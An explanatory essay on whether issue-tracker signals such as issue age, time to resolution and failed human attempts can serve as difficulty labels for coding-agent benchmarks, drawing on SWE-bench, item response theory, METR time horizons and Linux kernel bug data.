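# Issue age, time to resolution and failed human attempts as difficulty labels for coding-agent evaluations

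## Issue trackers, coding-agent tests and three proposed difficulty labels

An issue tracker is a database where a software project collects reports of bugs and requests for changes. Each entry, called an issue, has a number, a description, a discussion and a log of what people did about it. Open-source projects keep their trackers public, so anyone can look up when a user filed an issue, who took it on, and when the project added a fix to the code.

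Since 2023, researchers have also used these trackers to test coding agents, which are language models that search a codebase, edit files and run programs on their own. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 133 studies of such systems in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*. In the usual task they describe, the agent gets an issue description and a copy of the project's code, and has to produce a change that passes a set of tests. The people who run these evaluations want to know how hard each issue is, and the tracker's log seems like an easy way to find out. If an issue stayed open for three years, or if four programmers tried it and gave up, it was presumably hard. How reliable that inference is depends on what the log contains.

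### The life of one issue

In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported a small flaw in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern of permitted characters. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches either at the end of a text or just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse named the two places to change and called the change trivial.

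Django gave the issue the number 30257. First, in triage, the stage at which somebody decides whether a report is valid and worth acting on, a contributor moved the issue from "Unreviewed" to "Accepted". Ryan Schave became its owner, and its status changed from new to assigned. Next, a contributor opened a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can merge or close unmerged. A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the *start* of a name, and somebody set the flag "Patch needs improvement". The contributor found that the pattern already rejected such names, explained this and cleared the flag. The maintainers merged the change and closed the issue as fixed.

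Many projects use the tracker built into GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and its log is more detailed. GitHub's *Issue event types* lists the events that the site stores. Each event is stored with its time and the account that triggered it. The events include adding a label, assigning a person, mentioning the issue from elsewhere, requesting a review, submitting a review (with a verdict such as "approved" or "changes requested"), merging, closing and reopening. None of them shows how many hours anyone spent on the problem.

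Issue trackers don't always link an issue to the pull request that fixed it. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, a contributor can link a pull request to issue 10 by writing "fixes #10" in its description, and merging the pull request into the project's main line of code then closes the issue automatically. If the contributor writes this in a commit message instead (the note attached to a single saved change), the merge still closes the issue, but GitHub doesn't list the pull request as linked.

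An issue can be closed without being resolved. The manual page *gh-issue-close* lists three reasons for closing an issue with GitHub's command-line tool: completed, not planned and duplicate. The bot that GitHub offers for closing inactive issues marked them "completed" by default until its developers changed the default to "not planned". A tracker that used the bot before this change may therefore contain issues marked completed that nobody worked on.

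### From solved issue to test

The standard method for turning issues into tests comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and discarded candidates that would not install or run, or that had no test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

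Each task has four main parts:

- a snapshot of the repository as it stood before the fix;
- the text of the issue;
- the reference patch, meaning the human-written change that resolved the issue;
- the tests, which the agent does not see.

The agent reads the issue and edits the snapshot. The testers then apply its edits and run the tests. To solve a task, the agent must make all the failing tests pass without breaking a further set that passed before. There is no partial credit, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

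This recipe turned Grosse's report into the task django__django-11099. Its reference patch, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines. The number 11099 identifies the pull request, not the issue, and the date stored with each SWE-bench task is also the pull request's creation date. To find out how long the issue had been open by then, a tester has to look up the stored issue number in the tracker.

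Sometimes a pull request closes several issues. OpenAI describes a task from the mathematics library SymPy whose pull request closed three issues filed at different times. The task description covers only the last of them, while the hidden tests cover all three. The task therefore has three possible waiting times, and it isn't obvious which one to assign to it.

Because the recipe requires a merged fix, issues that are still open or were abandoned can't become tasks. Benchmarks of unsolved problems exist, but they need another way of grading because they have no reference patch to build tests from.

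### Why a solve rate is not enough

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks when it had to work from files that a search tool picked out. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand, was 80.9%. That is a big improvement, but it is much less clear how much models have improved on hard tasks.

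In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) looked at how long the engineers who checked the tasks thought each fix would take someone who knew the code. The engineers put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three of the 500 at more than four hours. About 91% of the benchmark therefore consists of fixes rated at under an hour, so an agent could score 80.9% without solving any task rated longer than that.

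One remedy is to group tasks by how often agents solve them. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran four models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and used the pass rates to divide the tasks into usually solved, inconsistently solved and usually failed. This is a sensible way to pick a balanced set of 31 tasks, which was the paper's aim, but it is circular as a general measure of difficulty. If "hard" means that current agents fail, then current agents fail on hard tasks by definition. The next generation of models will also change which tasks belong in each group.

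The agent failure rate, the share of agents or runs that fail a task, also reflects factors unrelated to difficulty. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name not given in the issue. A task like that looks extremely hard because its tests can reject correct solutions.

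Memorization can cause the opposite error, making a task look easier than it is. Given only the task ID of Grosse's issue, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the report, the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the fix. The answer was evidently in its training data, so its success on that task would not be evidence of how hard the task is.

Newer benchmarks also contain defective tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Together, these figures imply that the best model passed defective tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. A model can pass such tasks because some of the defects are tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. *What Makes Software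 Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites similar problems in the original SWE-bench, where resolution rates fell by more than half after two research teams filtered out leaked solutions and weak tests.

Evaluators therefore want a difficulty label that doesn't come from the agents themselves. Experts can estimate difficulty, but this takes their time and the estimates can be well off. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by the evaluation group METR in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four fixes rated at under 15 minutes. A tracker label takes almost no work to compute from an issue's history, and for an older issue that history was complete before any agent saw the task.

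### Three labels from the tracker

Time to resolution is the calendar time from the filing of an issue to its fix. The intuition is that harder problems take longer. Grosse's issue fits this intuition. The fix was tiny, the issue was flagged "Easy pickings" in the tracker, and its page gives "5 years ago" for both its opening and its closing, so it wasn't open for years. Short times are more trustworthy than long ones, because a fix that arrives two days after the report can't have taken its author more than two days of work, unless the author had solved the problem before filing it.

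When an issue takes a long time to resolve, the label can't distinguish a hard problem from a delay with other causes. In an earlier Django issue, *class AbstractUser*, number 21379, someone asked in November 2013 for usernames with letters from outside the basic English alphabet. A contributor closed it for lack of information, adding that such characters were "not allowed by design". Claude Paroz fixed it on 16 May 2016 in *Fixed #21379 -- Created auth-specific username validators*, which added the checks that Grosse's issue later corrected. At least part of that two-and-a-half-year delay reflects doubt about whether Django wanted the change at all.

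Issue age is the calendar time since filing, for issues that are still open. The rationale for using it is that the longer an issue stays open, the more people have had a chance to fix it and haven't. If a database crashes under heavy load, thousands of users complain, and the maintainers return to the problem every few months for four years without success, age is decent evidence of difficulty. But a four-year-old request for the same project to support a printer that two people own might take only an afternoon's work. The two issues differ in attention, the rate at which people able to solve an issue seriously try to, and age alone doesn't measure that.

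The number of failed attempts seems to avoid this problem, because it counts only serious tries that did not produce an accepted fix. If four experienced contributors each submit a pull request for the database crash, and all four pull requests corrupt data, the count of four is evidence that the issue is hard. This is close to what testers measure in agents, except that people make the attempts.

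It is hard to decide what counts as a failed attempt. A reviewer sent back the first version of the patch for Grosse's issue, so a script that treats every negative review as a failure would record one failed attempt at a two-line fix. Attempts can also go unrecorded when a programmer gives up without posting anything. Even published attempts may lack a link to the issue. Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* that only 2,419 of 52,203 pull requests in Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, had an explicit link to an existing issue. Many of the others surely had no issue to link to, but these figures don't show how many.

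### Some vocabulary from survival analysis

Time to resolution and issue age are both durations. Some issues are still open when the tracker data is collected, so their time to resolution is not yet known. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data, and its terms apply to issues almost unchanged.

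Imagine 100 issues that users file on the same day. A researcher watches them for three months and then stops.

| Month | Open at start | Fixed | Closed as "won't fix" | Open at end | Hazard of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 25 | 10% |

The survival curve is the share of issues still open at each age. Here it starts at 100% and falls to 50%, 30% and 25%.

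The hazard is the rate at which issues still open at a given age are resolved at that age. In the second month, 10 of the 50 remaining issues were fixed, so the hazard was 20% per month. The denominator is 50, not the original 100, because only open issues can be resolved. The hazard in this example halves every month. That might mean the remaining issues are harder or that people have stopped looking at them, but the table doesn't show which.

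The 25 issues still open at the end are right-censored, meaning the researcher knows only that each will take more than three months to fix, if anyone ever fixes it. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because the average for the 53 fixed issues, about 1.3 months (counting each up to the end of its month), excludes the issues that have taken longest. Alam and colleagues, who collected their data on 9 May 2026, kept open issues in their analysis of resolution times as right-censored observations. They also dropped all issues filed after 31 March, so that they could observe each remaining issue for at least five weeks.

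The 22 issues closed as "won't fix" had a competing outcome, which is an ending other than a fix that prevents a fix from being observed. Unlike the censored issues, their outcome is known. Whether to separate them from the fixed issues depends on the question. Alam and colleagues defined resolution as closure of any kind, which is reasonable for a study of how a community handles its workload and gives 75 resolved issues in the table. For a tester who wants to know how long fixes take, only 53 issues count as resolved.

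## Choosing what "difficulty" should mean

Django took two and a half years to resolve issue 21379. Whether that time is a bad difficulty label depends on what a tester wants to predict. The tester should compare the label with agents' results to see if it predicts how often they fail, or with the hours a person spends on the issue to see if it predicts how much work the issue takes. A label can do well on one comparison and badly on the other, because agents can solve an issue every time even if it takes a person a week.

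### Agent failure rate

The simplest measure counts failures. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, define a task's difficulty as:

difficulty = agents that failed the task ÷ agents that tried it

If 100 of 125 agents fail, the difficulty is 0.8. Agents that never ran the task don't count in either number.

The resulting order of tasks may depend on which agents were tested. Lee and colleagues checked this on SWE-bench Verified, where 125 agents had results for all 500 tasks. An agent here means a language model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. They divided the agents into two groups in four different ways. For each division, they ordered the tasks by failure rate within each group and compared the two orderings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

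| Groups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 12 OpenAI agents and 9 Anthropic agents, all on the same scaffold | .808 |
| 41 agents on the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 84 on others | .914 |
| Earlier and later submissions | .921 |
| Agents with lower and higher overall solve rates | .894 |

These correlations are high. Later agents fail less often, but the tasks that were hardest for earlier agents are mostly still the hardest for later ones. The scaffold comparison is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the same language model can appear in both groups. The comparison between providers avoids that problem. Its correlation is lower partly because the groups are small. With nine agents, a failure rate can take only ten values.

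A stable order isn't necessarily an order of difficulty, though. Flawed tests like those in OpenAI's audit reject correct solutions from every provider's agents, year after year, which makes the order more stable. Such defects probably account for a fair share of the tasks ranked hardest. Memorization can help agents pass a defective task anyway, which moves it back down the ranking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on at least one of them its reasoning included details from Django's release notes that were not in the issue.

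The failure rate also cannot distinguish between tasks at either extreme. Every task that no agent solves gets a difficulty of 1, whether the next model will solve it or no model will for ten years. This seriously limits its use for studying long-open issues, since many of them may be in this group.

### Item response theory

Failure rates become misleading when different agents have tried different tasks, because a task that only weak agents have tried looks harder than it is. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams, deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply to coding agents:

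P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose agents A and B have abilities of 1 and −1, and tasks X and Y have difficulties of 0 and 2. A's ability exceeds X's difficulty by 1, so A's chance of solving X is σ(1), or 73%. The chances for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

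| | Task X (β = 0) | Task Y (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Agent B (θ = −1) | 27% | 5% |

Now suppose the testers ran A only on Y and B only on X, many times each. Both tasks would have a failure rate of about 73% and look equally hard. But if A and B have also both run the same set of other tasks, those results will show that A is much stronger. The model can then rate Y as harder than X, because the stronger agent did no better on Y than the weaker one did on X.

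Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates them by looking for values that fit the record of successes and failures well. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every θ and every β would leave the predictions unchanged. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) therefore fixes the scale by setting the average ability to zero. Even then, a β of 2 doesn't correspond to a number of hours or to any other quantity outside the model.

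When every agent has tried every task, the Rasch model ranks tasks in the same order as the plain failure rate, because the number of agents that solved a task is the only thing about that task that affects its estimated difficulty. Using the model on the 125 agents with complete results on SWE-bench Verified would therefore not change the ranking, but it becomes useful when some agents haven't tried every task.

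Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, had such a patchy record, with results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. They used a version with one more number per task, called discrimination:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

The difficulty is now b, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is zero, every model has a 50% chance of passing, so the task doesn't measure ability. A task whose tests pass or fail roughly at random should have an a near zero. When Liu and colleagues removed half of their results and estimated difficulty again, the new ordering of tasks had a rank correlation of .97 with the original one.

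Item response theory doesn't remove the other weaknesses of failure rates. Krsteski and Meyer point out that the fitted difficulty can reflect anything about a task that affects success, including whether it is feasible, how strictly it is graded and how familiar the agents are with it. The method also provides little information about tasks that no agent solves. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, Liu and colleagues left out every task that all their models failed, because the difficulty estimates for such tasks are unreliable.

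### Human working time

Working time, the hours a person spends solving an issue, is expressed in a unit people understand and doesn't change when a new model comes out. Its disadvantage is that somebody has to measure or guess it.

SWE-bench Verified relies on guesses. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers labelling each one. Among other things, they estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it. The 500 tasks that OpenAI selected fall into these bands:

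| Estimated working time | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 |

The upper bands contain few tasks even though OpenAI included as many long ones as it could. Its figures imply that about 380 of the 1,699 screened tasks had estimates of an hour or more. Only 45 of those remained after OpenAI removed tasks with vague descriptions, unfair tests or other major problems. That is about one in eight, compared with more than one in three of the shorter tasks, so a benchmark builder who wants long tasks will have to screen more candidates to find sound ones. The rate is presumably lower because a bigger change leaves more room for a description to omit something that the tests check.

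The estimates are for an engineer who can find the solution, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks. If only one engineer in ten could fix a certain bug, and that engineer needed 20 minutes, the task would belong in the second band.

METR mostly measures working time instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt tasks and timed them. They took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, a type of average that suits quantities with a long upper tail (for one hour and four hours it gives two hours, not two and a half). They used these averages to express an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. It doesn't measure how long the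 agent can run or how long it takes to complete a task.

To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is now the steepness of the curve, not difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, if the steepness is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 73% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 27% on a four-hour task. The curve has almost the same form as the Rasch model, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from agents' results. Each agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other agents performed.

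Many of the tasks are now too easy for current models. Since 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set had few very long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses. With so few very long tasks, small choices in the analysis also affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

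METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for these very long tasks are estimates. Measuring them would mean paying several experts to work on the same problem for weeks, so the case for a cheaper label is strongest for these tasks.

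### Where human time and agent difficulty part ways

On average, tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. Liu and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with the human times for METR's tasks and found a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

The relationship is much looser over shorter ranges. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve instead of the straight line to data from 228 METR tasks and 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for models than a 3-minute one. The 15-minute boundary between the two largest bands of SWE-bench Verified falls in the middle of this range. The two scales don't match exactly, since METR's workers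 were new to the code and the SWE-bench estimates assume some familiarity with it. Still, the longer human times alone are not a good reason to expect the second band to be much harder for agents than the first.

Tasks that take humans the same time can vary a lot in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So to a large extent, the agent can do some two-hour tasks and can't do others, rather than having an even chance on each, and human time doesn't show which ones it can do.

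Kwa and colleagues ran three models on real issues from an internal METR repository, and its maintainers graded the results from 0 (wrong) to 1 (ready to merge). Three of the issues had each taken a maintainer about five minutes.

| Issue | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 9-2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Issue 1 was a missing folder, and the error message included the path. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It was the easiest issue for the maintainers, but the models never completed it in about 30 runs. These models date from 2024 and current ones would surely do better, but the example shows that a task that takes a maintainer five minutes isn't always easy. A maintainer already knows what the code is for, while an outside contractor took about an hour and a half on the same issue, so part of the disagreement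 is about whose working time to use.

A fix can also be short but hard to find. Grosse's report about Django usernames included the faulty pattern and its correction. If Grosse had reported only that some exported user lists contained stray blank lines, the fix would still have changed only two characters, but somebody would first have had to suspect the username check and then remember an odd rule about `$` in Python. That might take anywhere from a moment to a whole day, depending on the programmer. An agent's success would depend on whether it could trace the symptom to its cause, and patch size doesn't measure how hard that is.

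Long but routine work causes the opposite disagreement. Replacing an outdated function call in 300 files might take a person two days, while an agent could write a script that does it in minutes. METR keeps most such work out of its measurements by requiring each task to be a coherent unit that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Issue trackers have no such rule, so a single issue may involve correcting every page of a manual. Its long working time would be weak evidence that agents will fail.

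### Matching the measure to the use

For ranking tasks within one benchmark, the agent failure rate is the best target, provided that the same agents have tried every task and defective tasks have been removed. It is easy to compute, it directly measures what the tester cares about, and the order it gives is stable across the groups that Lee and colleagues compared. A tracker label only has to reproduce that order. If every issue waited ten times as long as the work on it took, time to resolution would rank the issues exactly as working time does. When some agents have not tried every task, item response theory is the better choice. It can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) combines it with records of earlier agents' runs to estimate a new agent's full score from a small subset of tasks.

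Raw failure rates don't work for comparing benchmarks. If agents fail 30% of the tasks in one benchmark and 60% in another, the second may have harder tasks or may simply have attracted weaker agents. Something has to connect the two sets of results. Lee and colleagues use two agents that ran on all their benchmarks, one based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o, to put predicted failure rates on each benchmark's scale. Ge and colleagues found that complete agents rarely appear on several leaderboards, but that their parts often do. They therefore split ability into one number for the language model and another for the scaffold:

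P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

A model that ran with one scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and another on Terminal-Bench can now help link the two benchmarks. Item response theory difficulty is therefore the natural target for comparing benchmarks, as long as their agents have enough models or scaffolds in common.

Forecasting needs a difficulty scale that stays fixed as models improve and whose upper end is meaningful before any model reaches it. Failure rates meet neither requirement. Human working time is much better, because people can understand and later check a forecast that agents will handle week-long tasks by some date. Item response theory can help estimate missing times. Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks to convert fitted difficulty into hours, applied the conversion to other benchmarks, and estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. This is close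 to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had found, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both scales are based on METR's human times.

Forecasts of growth can tolerate some kinds of error in the human times. If every human time is overestimated by a factor of three, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found roughly this pattern in METR's data. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

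Errors that differ between easy and hard tasks are more dangerous. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with the time estimates from SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the annotators especially underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would have made weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep. A tracker label could easily have the opposite bias. If projects leave trivial issues open for months, the label will overstate the difficulty of easy tasks, and progress will look slower than it is.

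## Separating working time from waiting time

Projects can leave trivial issues open for months, sometimes even after somebody has solved them. *An Empirical Study on Factors Impacting Bug Fixing Time* (Zhang, Khomh and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Eclipse, a programming environment, that a developer fixed in eight minutes on the day of the report, 8 September 2008. Nobody changed its status to "resolved" until 24 February 2011, so its time to resolution is nearly two and a half years. The project assigned another Eclipse bug to a developer in October 2006, but the editing didn't start until March 2011.

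Both bugs would rank as very hard by time to resolution. How much such cases distort the label depends on how much waiting time varies between issues and whether it correlates with difficulty.

### Attention times success

A simple model helps here. Suppose that people try to solve an issue *a* times per week on average, at random moments, and that each try has the same chance *p* of producing an accepted fix. It takes 1/p tries on average to get one success, and the tries are on average 1/a weeks apart. The average time to resolution is therefore 1/(a × p) weeks, and the rate at which the issue closes is the inverse of that:

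closing rate = a × p

Here *a* is attention and *p* represents difficulty, with a low *p* meaning a hard issue. The closing rate is the hazard of a fix, and in this model it does not change as the issue ages.

Two very different issues can have the same closing rate:

| | Issue A | Issue B |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per week | 1 | 1/16 |
| Chance of success per try | 5% | 80% |
| Closing rate per week | 5% | 5% |
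| Average time to resolution | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Average number of failed attempts | 19 | 0.25 |

Issue A is hard and popular, while issue B is easy but people look at it only about three times a year. Collecting more resolution times wouldn't distinguish them, because thousands of issues like A would produce the same survival curve as thousands like B.

A record of attempts would help a lot in telling A from B. An attempt fails 95% of the time on A and 20% of the time on B, so one failed attempt multiplies the odds that an issue is of type A by 4.75, and two multiply them by about 23. Quiet periods also help, because the probability of ten weeks without an attempt is about 1 in 22,000 for A but more than half for B. A tester therefore needs to know when people attempted an issue and how each attempt ended, but trackers record both incompletely.

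Under this model, time to resolution ranks two issues in the wrong order when the harder one gets enough extra attention to close sooner. A crash that destroys users' data might get two tries a week, each with a 10% chance of success, and close after five weeks on average. A spelling mistake in an error message, which anyone who looked could fix, might get a look only twice a year and take 26 weeks. It makes sense for projects to put more effort into issues that do more harm. If those issues also tend to be hard, the extra attention will partly cancel the effect of difficulty on time to resolution, but that effect will be exaggerated if people avoid issues that look hard.

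Real attempts don't quite fit the model's assumptions. A failed attempt often leaves a partial diagnosis that helps the next person, which raises *p* over time. The model also assumes that attempts take no time. This matters little when a fix takes hours and the wait takes weeks, but for an issue that needs a month of rewriting, the working time has to be added to the result.

There is decent evidence that time to resolution varies a lot for reasons other than difficulty. *Bug Analysis Towards Bug Resolution Time Prediction* (Özkan, Heegaard and colleagues, 2024) compared the ten people who had reported the most bugs in ONAP, a system for managing telecommunications networks. For bugs of the second-highest priority, the longest median time to resolution among these reporters was 35 times the shortest. Some reporters may specialize in harder parts of the system, and some surely write clearer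 reports, but it is hard to believe that one person's bugs are 35 times as much work as another's.

Marks, Zou and Hassan (2011), in *Studying the Fix-Time for Bugs in Large Open Source Projects*, trained a classifier to predict whether the Eclipse and Mozilla projects would fix a bug within three months, a year or three years. It was right about 65% of the time. For Mozilla, the most useful predictors were the bug's filing date and the part of the software it affected. The filing date could easily reflect how busy the developers were, but it has no obvious connection with how hard a bug is.

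The size of a project's community seems to be a poor guide to how much attention an issue gets. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) examined repositories of scientific workflow systems, which run the steps of a data analysis in order. The number of contributors had a negligible effect on how long issues took, while repositories with more issues were slower to resolve them. This fits the model, because *a* is the attention that one issue gets, and a large community may be busy with other issues.

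### Where the time goes in the Linux kernel

The most detailed breakdown of waiting time comes from the Linux kernel. Google's syzbot continuously feeds the kernel automatically generated inputs and reports the crashes. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected 6,946 fixed bugs that syzbot had found and linked each one to its crash reports, patches, review discussions and final fix. They measured time from the first crash syzbot recorded, which is a slightly different starting point from when an issue is filed.

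The median bug took 35 days and the mean was 138 days. About 13% took more than a year, and the slowest took seven and a half years. Bai and colleagues left out 364 bugs that were still open, so these figures understate the true times. Survival methods address this problem.

The fixes themselves were mostly tiny. The median fix changed five lines in one file, and two thirds of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer. It is tempting to conclude that nearly all of the 35 days was waiting, but a five-line fix can take weeks to find. The dates of the intermediate steps are better evidence. For 3,371 bugs with a complete sequence of dates, Bai and colleagues calculated what share of each bug's total time went to each stage, and then averaged the shares:

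| Stage | Average share of the time |
|---|---|
| First crash to first posted patch | 51% |
| Visible revision of the patch | 4% |
| Other review and acceptance | 11% |
| Merge to syzbot's confirmation of the fix | 35% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 35% after merging is the time until syzbot confirms that the bug no longer occurs, with a median of 7 days and a mean of 71. This delay is unrelated to difficulty because the fix is already in the kernel. A tester can exclude it by ending the measurement at the merge. On GitHub the delay often doesn't arise, because the merge closes a linked issue.

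The 51% before the first patch is much harder to interpret because it includes both days when nobody looked at the bug and days when somebody was looking for the cause. The median time to the first reply from a person was 6 days, and the median time to the first posted patch was 7. One can't strictly subtract one median from the other, but the figures suggest that a typical bug gets a patch soon after somebody notices it. Bai and colleagues describe this stage as a bottleneck of human attention. They also caution that the dates show where the delay occurs but not why, and that complexity, the quality of the crash report and maintainer availability may all contribute.

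Times also varied widely between parts of the kernel. Among the fifteen parts with the most fixed bugs, the medians ranged from 6 days for io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, to 212 days for BPF, which runs small programs supplied by users inside the kernel. The file system ext4 had a median of 85 days, and memory management 17. Bai and colleagues attribute the long times partly to difficulty, since a BPF fix has to preserve strict safety guarantees, and the short times partly to attention, since some of the quick parts have a single responsive maintainer. Comparing bugs only within one part of the kernel would remove much of the difference in attention, but also any real difference in difficulty between BPF and the rest. I think that is usually a good trade for a tester, because a 35-fold gap is too large to attribute to difficulty without further evidence.

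Changes over the years support the same conclusion. The median was 471 days for 2017 and 291 days for 2018, then fell to between 15 and 25 days from 2019 onwards. According to Bai and colleagues, the early figures reflect a backlog of old bugs that developers cleared after syzbot's launch. Kernel bugs presumably didn't become that much easier to fix in 2019. Pooling bugs from all these years would therefore label many of the early ones as very hard simply because of when syzbot started.

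The same data also contains evidence that time to resolution partly reflects difficulty. In about a tenth of the fixes, developers had to change code outside the directory where the crash occurred. In one case, the kernel crashed while reading the options for mounting a file system, but the fault was in the security code, where modules disagreed about what a return value meant. Tracing a crash to a distant cause is hard for agents as well as developers. Bugs fixed outside the crash directory took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for the rest.

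The time to a fix also varies with the type of failure. Hangs, where the system stops responding and the symptom may reveal little about the cause, took a median of 111 days. Null-pointer errors, which usually crash close to the faulty line, took 26. So the time to a fix partly reflects difficulty. But the gap between 55 and 33 days is a factor of 1.7, which is small compared with the 35-fold range between parts of the kernel. Even that gap may include some waiting, because a crash report that points to the wrong part of the kernel can easily reach the wrong people first.

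Data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory without coordinating, had the shortest median time of all, 15 days, even though developers can almost never get a small program that reliably triggers one. The lack of such a program should make these bugs hard to debug, but Bai and colleagues suggest that they have a clear, local signature, so a developer may be able to see the problem from the report without reproducing it.

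### Whose working time?

Removing all the waiting would still leave the question of whose hours to count. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors work on issues from METR's internal repository, the same small set on which they tested three models. They started with five issues and split one of them in two. For four of the resulting six tasks they have times from both groups:

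| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor's solution was graded 0.25, which means it still needed changes before a maintainer could merge it. The contractor on issue 9-2 also worked on a slightly different version of the task. Four issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio, but errors in timing are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

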